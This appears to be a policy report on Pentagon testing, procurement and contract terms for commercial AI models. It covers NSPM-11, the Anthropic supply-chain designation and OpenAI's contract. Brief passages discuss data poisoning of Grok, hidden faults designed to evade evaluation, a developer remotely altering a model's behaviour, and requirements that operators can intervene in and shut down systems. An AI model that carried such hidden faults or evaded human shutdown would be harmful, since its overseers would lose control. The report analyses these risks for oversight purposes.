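Section 1533 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The section isn't limited to weapons, so the framework could include chatbots and other general-purpose models that the directive doesn't cover.

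The framework's effect on commercial practice will depend largely on whose evidence the Pentagon accepts. If it relies on developers' system cards, the framework will make commercial practice the military standard. If Pentagon staff or outside laboratories run their own tests, developers will have a reason to run similar tests first, perhaps on the version they sell to the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation forecasts that the assessments will set precedents, but nobody can check this until the framework exists.

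### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It is an order to officials, and under its last section it creates no right that a company or citizen could enforce in court.

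The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt, not just AI in weapons, is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test, evaluate, validate and verify it. This includes general-purpose models, since agencies must also make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to national security staff without delay.

Some of the memorandum's definitions are demanding. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance even outside its intended operating conditions, whereas the directive requires AI in weapons to be robust only according to its design requirements. If the Army ordered a classifier for daylight and fog, the classifier could meet the directive's wording without being tested in snow. The memorandum's definition would cover snow and many other conditions that nobody had listed. But the memorandum doesn't specify how much performance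 the classifier must maintain, so officials still have to choose a pass mark.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews from then on. It leaves the directive's content largely open, but the update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of faster adoption with rigorous testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in the rules on autonomous weapons.

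A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect American and allied troops if the revision compressed testing, sped up deployment or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the short deadline also concerned him.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate*, published the week the deadline expired, still treated the update as something to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since then. A law from the end of 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so Congress should know whether the update has been issued. Without a public replacement, the 2023 text remains the best guide to what programs must do.

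The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, were to submit the methods to two White House officials. The methods must have "appropriate classification levels" and are to be published after review only "where appropriate". Officials could have met the deadline without publishing anything, so it is not publicly clear whether they met it.

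Any company could read the Orange Book, but only developers with cleared staff could learn from classified methods, so publishing the methods would matter a great deal for civilian practice.

Agencies also had to update their purchasing procedures by the same October date so that national security staff could quickly get the most advanced models, closing the gap with what the public can use. Slow tests would defeat that aim, so officials will probably favour automated tests or accept some evidence from the developer.

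In a separate order, the memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days to issue a policy on using AI in national security systems. The policy should "maximize consistency" with the rules for other government systems, as far as appropriate. The memorandum cites M-25-21, the 2025 guidance for civilian agencies, which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring for high-impact uses.

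This could let a supplier prepare one set of evidence for a civilian agency and a military one. However, it doesn't extend defense standards to commercial products, because the new policy is based on civilian policy and covers how the government uses AI. A developer's consumer chatbot is affected only if the developer decides to produce the same evidence for everyone.

A less prominent passage directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. If agencies pay for a better way to detect when a model fails to follow its instructions, developers could use it in civilian products too. The funding might change what companies can do without requiring them to do it, as with the defense research that Moretti and colleagues studied.

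### The defense bill for 2027

Congress could put much of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft encourages the military to use autonomous weapons as much as possible, but it would also write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing, verification and validation. The Pentagon could then no longer remove the review process by rewriting its own directive.

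The draft is also more specific about design. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene, shut them down and take manual control. They would also have to give controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These duties would still fall on the Pentagon, but a program can't keep such records unless the supplier's software produces them. A company that wanted to sell targeting software would therefore have good reason to build in logging early, which is the kind of effect Allenhöfer hopes purchasing criteria will have.

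The draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation has benefited greatly from sharing such reports, and civilian developers could learn from the military's if the Pentagon released them. The operational test director would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, which could leave too few staff to do the testing.

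The version the House committee approved on 5 June would leave more to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require the department to update its policies while considering many of the same issues, but gives fewer details. A House Armed Services subcommittee text would also let the Pentagon set up regional testing and evaluation hubs. If outside companies could use them, these hubs might ease the shortage of independent testing laboratories that could hold civilian developers back, but they would do little for a warehouse supplier if they were reserved for weapons programs.

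Lawmakers had not settled the contents of the Senate bill, identified as S. 4784 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, at the start of December, so its AI provisions are not yet binding. Lobbying continued in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include protections in the final act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

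### The rules compared

In the table, "performance" includes reliability and human control, and "security" means protection against theft, tampering and attack.

| Instrument | Force | Who has to act | Subject | Does it cover general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding Pentagon policy; the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review | Pentagon offices | Performance, security and ethics | Only as part of a weapon |
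| Operational testing manual (2024) | Pentagon procedure; access to a supplier's data depends on the contract | Testers and program staff | Performance and security | Not generative AI, as issued |
| Responsible AI Guidelines (2021) | Apply to the Defense Innovation Unit's projects | Project teams, including suppliers | Ethics and performance | Yes, within a project |
| Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | Voluntary | Program teams | Ethics and performance | Yes |
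| 2026 act, section 1513 | Law; reaches companies through contract rules and certification | The Pentagon, then suppliers | Security | Yes, if the Pentagon buys them |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Law; framework due by June 2027 | The Pentagon | Assessment of models, with details left to the framework | Yes, if the Pentagon uses them |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Law | The Pentagon | Notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon |
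| NSPM-11 (2026) | Presidential order that outsiders can't enforce in court | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies | Performance and security | Yes |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Not yet law | The Pentagon | Performance, incident records and limits on nuclear use | In weapons, and possibly in other military uses |

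## How the Pentagon tests the commercial AI it buys

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half. In January 2026, he told the department to prepare to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. These decisions affect how much testing the Pentagon can do and how much evidence it is likely to request from suppliers.

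### The cut to the test office

Hegseth ordered the cut in a memorandum of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He justified it with an internal review that had found redundant "non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he also projected savings of $300 million a year and ended contractor support within seven days.

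Published staff figures differ because some count people and others count authorised posts. Military Times (2025) reported that 94 people worked in the office before the cut, and that the order allowed 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Defense News cites a GAO audit for the number of civilian posts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People working in the office | 94 | 46, as ordered |
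| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programs on the office's oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The oversight list did not shrink only because of the cut. Some programs had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on programs outside their expertise. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which may have been the part best placed to work out how to test AI. But GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any case of this happening.

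Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut to the Pentagon's test office "reckless and damaging". Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cut could get weapons into service faster but risked losing independent oversight. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, a group of lawmakers complained that the department had still provided no analysis to justify the cut and had taken the test office's unclassified annual reports off its website.

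Most commercial AI would probably not have come before this office anyway, because the office's strictest duties concern major weapon programs. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast route for prototypes and urgent purchases through which new technology often enters the military. Its staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational testing. An AI prototype bought this way might never be independently tested.

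### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The announcement describes a "commercial-first approach" and does not mention testing.

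That omission proves little, since a press release need not describe tests, and testing often follows a prototype agreement. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* notes that research and experimental contracts might not require testing or a risk assessment. Khlaaf replied that such checks were necessary because the Pentagon wanted the models for critical national security problems.

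The Pentagon used other transaction agreements. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), such agreements attract companies that don't usually sell to the government, but they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

An unnamed former contracting official said that the Pentagon's award to xAI "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. The quotation comes from Senator Warren's office (2025), which was criticising the award. Even if the account is accurate, it shows that the selection was hurried but does not establish what tests anyone ran.

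The Intercept quoted Pentagon contracts with AI companies that schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own future models. It makes some sense to ask developers, who know their models best, but they also want to sell the next model, so the Pentagon would need someone else to check the forecast.

Someone in government tested at least one of the four companies' models. In March 2026 Senator Warren's office cited a Wall Street Journal report on xAI's chatbot, Grok. People who had reviewed Grok for government use said that in recent tests it had been more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which manipulated data corrupts a model. The account gives no scores and does not identify the testers, so it is unclear how thorough the testing was.

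### The strategy of January 2026

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) directed CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The wording leaves officials free to hold back a particular model. But the strategy makes fast delivery "a primary procurement criterion", which gives developers a commercial reason to meet the target.

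Suppose two companies offer the Army equally good chatbots. One promises each new version within three weeks of release, and the other asks for ten weeks so that soldiers can try it first. This criterion favors the first company. Allenhöfer's proposed scoring for robustness would favor the second if the trial made its product more reliable.

The strategy makes "model objectivity" another primary criterion and gives CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for it. Hegseth wanted models without "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. The Pentagon was therefore willing to set its own test for general-purpose models, though to address a political concern rather than reliability in combat. Tillipman objects that the strategy neither defines objectivity nor gives contracting officers a way to check it.

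The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approvals. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could waive the Pentagon's AI testing manual and most other test requirements that might apply to a commercial model, though not the operational test that Congress requires for major weapon programs.

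The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs the board, sets policy for developmental testing and, since August 2025, has supervised CDAO, whose job is to speed up AI adoption. Combining these duties may resolve disputes quickly, but it makes the same official responsible for the tests, for waiving them and for the schedule that testing might delay.

Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace a waived requirement. For example, if the board waived a field trial of the vehicle classifier, it could require soldiers to confirm every label for the first three months. Tillipman objects more broadly that officials must now defend oversight case by case, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are removing the people who would defend it.

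A supplier thinking of relying on a waiver needs to know how often the board grants them. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't estimate the rate. Suppliers that deal with the board may have a better idea.

### The department's case for speed

Commercial models improve within months, so a long approval process leaves troops with old ones. Hegseth considers this a danger in itself, and said in a January speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He had said in an earlier speech that the aim was "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon would accept a greater chance that a new product disappoints so that soldiers are less likely to face an enemy without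 the tools they need.

Some of the department's critics agree that the old process was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many barriers long overdue, although Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. They report that a single authority to operate, the security approval for using software on a government network, can take 12 to 18 months. If a developer releases a new version every four months, a model that takes a year to approve would be three versions old by the time the Pentagon could use it.

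The security review for an authority to operate checks whether the software would endanger the network, while a performance test checks whether it does what the supplier claims. Kane and Chaudhry want to make the security review faster and keep the performance test independent. The strategy treats both as blockers, but Kane and Chaudhry's figures on delay all concern security and accreditation, so they don't show that performance testing kept new models from the troops.

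The department's strategy also calls for putting AI in operators' hands and "gathering feedback within days not years". This can work well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a chatbot fills in an officer's travel form incorrectly, the finance office will soon point out the error. But an analyst may never find out that software has labeled a civilian truck as military. The strategy applies the same 30-day target to both uses.

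### What 30 days leaves room for

Operational tests vary greatly in length, so this comparison uses an invented schedule. Suppose the Army wants to test a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports. It needs two weeks to write realistic tasks and train the users, four weeks to run the trial and three weeks to analyse the results. That is 63 days, more than twice the 30-day limit, and technicians also need some of those 30 days to install and secure the software.

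A shorter test can still find common faults. Suppose ten reviewers each check 60 summaries a day, 600 in total. If the chatbot invents a fact in one summary out of every 1,000, they need to check about 3,000 summaries, or five working days' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 summaries, the same chance requires checking about 30,000, which takes ten weeks. If a million people each requested one summary a day, that rarer fault would still affect about 100 summaries daily.

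Automated benchmarks can cover far more cases if someone has already written the correct answers. Within a month, testers could run them, have attackers probe the chatbot for a week, and ask a small group of analysts to try it. But they would struggle to find out whether tired analysts in several units notice the chatbot's mistakes, which is the kind of question operational testing is meant to answer.

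Waiting for the full test would delay the Army less than the strategy implies. Suppose a developer releases a model every 90 days and the Army begins testing each one on its release date. Each model would enter service after 63 days instead of the target of 30, so the Army would always be an extra 33 days behind the public. That could matter in a war, but it is much shorter than the "months or years" the strategy criticizes. The Army would avoid both delays if developers let it test models before public release.

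A compromise would be to test each use thoroughly once, then repeat only the quick tests for each new model. The Army could rerun the full trial if the results of the quick tests changed noticeably. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires something like this for weapon software. With a chatbot, however, a new model may fail in ways the old tests don't cover.

### GenAI.mil

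The department's largest use of commercial models is GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, and the Pentagon planned to offer it to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

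In January, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the site later that month. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it arrived on 31 August, together with a military version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but its dispute with the company prevented this. Grok was seven months late despite Hegseth's enthusiasm for speed, and the public record doesn't show whether security reviews, performance tests or something unrelated caused the delay.

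The Pentagon's press releases indicated that both new products had cleared Impact Level 5, the security standard for cloud systems that handle sensitive unclassified data. Meeting that standard does not show that a chatbot's answers are accurate, so a cleared product could still invent regulations.

DefenseScoop reported that after the launch in December, users and experts worried about an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation beforehand. The Pentagon may have run evaluations they had not seen, but it had no approved operational test for generative models.

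The strategy directs CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Evidence on mission effects could reveal a bad model if someone collects it carefully. Usage is easier to count, but staff may rely heavily on a convenient chatbot without noticing its mistakes.

The General Services Administration, a civilian agency, has described a more systematic approach. It runs USAi, which offers chatbots from several developers to federal staff. Its officials told GAO that they run a range of performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their higher prices. They also test products before awarding multiyear contracts. Continuous testing of commercial chatbots is therefore practical for a government buyer, though the better-documented example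 comes from outside the Pentagon.

### Tests the Pentagon still pays for

GAO's review of AI purchasing also contains evidence of careful military testing. Officials at Maven, the imagery analysis project, gave small contracts to several AI companies and tried their products before making larger purchases. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared infrastructure for military AI, has a contract for test and evaluation services. Contracts like this could support the independent laboratories that civilian developers may lack, but GAO doesn't say whether the firm that tests for Linchpin also works for civilian customers.

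Maven also became stricter with its suppliers. The Pentagon originally funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted new technology as fast as possible. After officials found that they couldn't hold companies to their weekly deliverables, they wrote performance requirements and measures into later contracts. However, GAO examined agreements awarded up to February 2025, so this trend predates both the cut to the test office and the new strategy.

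The best public test result for Maven comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that compared the software with human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, and the analysts 84%. A comparison with people doing the same job is much more useful to a commander than a benchmark score alone. But readers can't tell from these percentages whether Maven mostly missed real targets or mislabeled harmless objects, and the software may have changed a great deal since then.

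Other efforts are less developed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a central hub, led by CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, to make benchmarking a permanent part of military testing. Its title implies that the Pentagon has so far relied on pilot programs. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an AI evaluation team in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its deadlines and set up neither. The model assessment framework under section 1533 has a later deadline.

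### Who is left to judge the results

Officials from all five agencies in GAO's purchasing review had trouble choosing methods for testing AI. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said well-defined universal tests don't yet exist. The Pentagon also had no policy requiring officials to record what they learned from an AI purchase. An Army team that discovered a useful contract term or a weakness in a supplier's model had no regular way to pass it on. The Pentagon agreed to fix this.

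Federal purchasing guidance and the Pentagon's AI manual both recommend withholding test data from the supplier. A developer that adopted this practice for its own products might therefore be responding to civilian buyers as much as to military ones.

Inside CDAO, the Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department then had 378 AI uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, or 126 for each filled post. This ratio overstates the division's workload, because the armed services and defense agencies do much of the work themselves.

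Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the same GAO report, adds that the department's coordinating council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The lapse began more than a year before the January strategy, so Hegseth's emphasis on speed can't have started it. The blog also describes an Air Force complaint that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. One would expect this difficulty if officials buy closed models on commercial terms.

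The Department of War's Office of Inspector General has published little about the Pentagon's AI purchases. A 2024 evaluation looked only at the strategy and policy of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and left CDAO's buying of AI products for a possible later review. In June 2026 the inspector general began checking whether the department had acted on earlier recommendations (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). Two of the five earlier reports listed in the announcement are classified.

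### Commercial norms or less testing

Commercial norms replace military ones only if the Pentagon accepts a supplier's evidence where it used to require its own. That didn't happen with the cut to the test office. When the office stopped overseeing a program whose testing was incomplete, no commercial evaluation took over its role. The cut reduced independent scrutiny of weapons in general, most of which have no close civilian equivalent.

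No established operational test for general-purpose models ever existed for commercial evaluations to replace. The Pentagon excluded generative AI from its manual in 2024 but then bought the models. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department now relies on suppliers' benchmarks. If they are right, commercial practice became the military standard because nothing else was ready, and the 30-day target makes it harder to develop an alternative. The contracts in which the department asks companies to forecast their own models' risks also suggest this reliance on suppliers. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on staff cuts, since it comes mainly from one critical essay and a few quoted contract terms.

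Maven shows that neither outcome is inevitable. Its officials bought commercial software, tested it against competing products and gradually demanded more. They had a defined task, people who already did it and years to improve their contracts. Officials buying a chatbot that arrives within a month and serves 1.7 million people for thousands of purposes have none of those advantages.

The January strategy rewards a frontier developer for quickly delivering the product it already sells. It gives the developer little reason to add military tests to its civilian releases, and some reason to avoid any test that would delay them. A company that sells a narrower tool to a project like Maven has a stronger incentive to measure its errors carefully, because its next contract may depend on the results.

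Classified evidence could show that the Pentagon's testing is better or worse than the public record suggests. In February 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, but it lists the report as classified, with no redacted version available. Kane and Chaudhry assert that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Outsiders certainly can't, but the claim about insiders is hard to support because there may be test records that Kane and Chaudhry haven't seen. Secrecy also doesn't explain every gap in the public record, since the test office's annual reports were unclassified and public until the Pentagon took them down.

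## Contract terms between the Pentagon and frontier developers

In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with one AI supplier over safety terms, and another supplier published part of its Pentagon contract. The dispute was mostly about limits on use rather than testing standards. For the vehicle classifier, a limit on use would be "the Army may not use this software to attack people", while a testing standard would be "the software must find 90% of the trucks in a withheld set of images". A contract can contain one without the other, but they are connected because a company may refuse a use when its own tests suggest that the model would do the job badly.

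### The "any lawful use" clause

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the government may use the system for any lawful purpose, including those that the developer's usage policy normally forbids.

The strategy also directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The directive would then also rule out models whose developers trained them to refuse lawful requests.

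Under the clause, the supplier can no longer make permission for a sensitive use depend on the model first passing the supplier's own tests. The clause doesn't lower any military testing standard. Directive 3000.09 still binds Pentagon officials, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy did not explicitly rescind the department's earlier position on human control of weapons.

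Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration has drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies. It would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce those limits or see how the Pentagon used the model.

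In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It based these judgments about Claude on its training and testing of the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

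This was the closest the dispute came to being about T&E. Anthropic had judged its own product unfit for a purpose, and the Pentagon wanted to make that judgment itself. Military practice supports the Pentagon here, since operational testers, not manufacturers, normally decide whether a system is fit for use. But the "any lawful use" clause did not require the Pentagon to test Claude for either purpose before using it.

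### Why the Pentagon rejected the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who negotiated with the company, gave more specific reasons. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also warned that the company could change the model's behaviour during a war.

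The distrust grew in January, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, cites media reports that this was the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

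Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon's position, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, similarly observes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly.

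### The designation

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

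Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly and, according to Lawfare, could shut a company out of all federal contracts. Rozenshtein wrote in February that the government had used the 2018 act only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Anthropic challenged the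 section 3252 designation in California and the 2018 act designation in the appeals court in Washington, where Congress had assigned such cases.

Neither designation was as broad as Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

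### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against them on 27 August. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and Lin did not think openly insisting on a contract term came close to qualifying. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case depended on whether it could trust the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

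The Washington court read the 2018 act differently. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supply chain risk under the act includes the possibility that any person, even with good intentions, might "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

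Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

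Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deceptive and subversive acts and that Congress did not intend the law to reach a contractor that honestly enforces its stated restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer and Communications Industry Association similarly complained of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

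Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act stands in the meantime.

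Neither ruling entitles a developer to sell to the military on its own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the same, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The litigation is about how severely the Pentagon may punish a developer that refuses its terms. If the September ruling survives, a developer that insists on a safety limit risks losing both its own contract and its work for other defense contractors. The majority's reasoning might extend to technical safeguards, since training a new version to refuse more requests also changes what the product will do.

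### The testing that came to light

The California case also produced a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, describing how the Pentagon tests Claude. Before anyone may use a new version in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate it independently. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work.

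Anthropic had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could check its models, but the government did not dispute Anthropic's account and relied on it in its own arguments. The account therefore weakens Kane and Chaudhry's claim that the department depends on suppliers' benchmarks, at least for Claude. However, it includes no scores and does not show whether ordinary users took part, as they would in operational testing.

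Lin also noted that the Pentagon never explained why these tests would miss hidden biases or a gradual change in behaviour. One possible reason is that evaluators can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model might receive, so they could miss a fault designed to appear in rare circumstances. But that limitation applies to every supplier's model, and the Pentagon kept buying models from Anthropic's competitors.

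### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. It published some of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says it will not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Two of these closely resemble the uses Anthropic refused.

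The published wording is weaker than that list. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no law or policy requires human control, the restriction doesn't apply. According to Tillipman, the outcomes differed because Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the government interprets.

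The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions. The Pentagon already had that duty. Repeating it in the contract might give OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon skipped the tests, but it doesn't add any tests, set a passing standard or give OpenAI a right to see the results.

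The only testing requirement in the published wording may also rarely apply, because it concerns uses that OpenAI mostly expects not to occur. The directive covers AI only when it is part of a weapon, and OpenAI provides its models only from cloud servers. OpenAI says this rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device itself. However, a drone with a good data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server, so the cloud restriction alone does not rule out such weapons.

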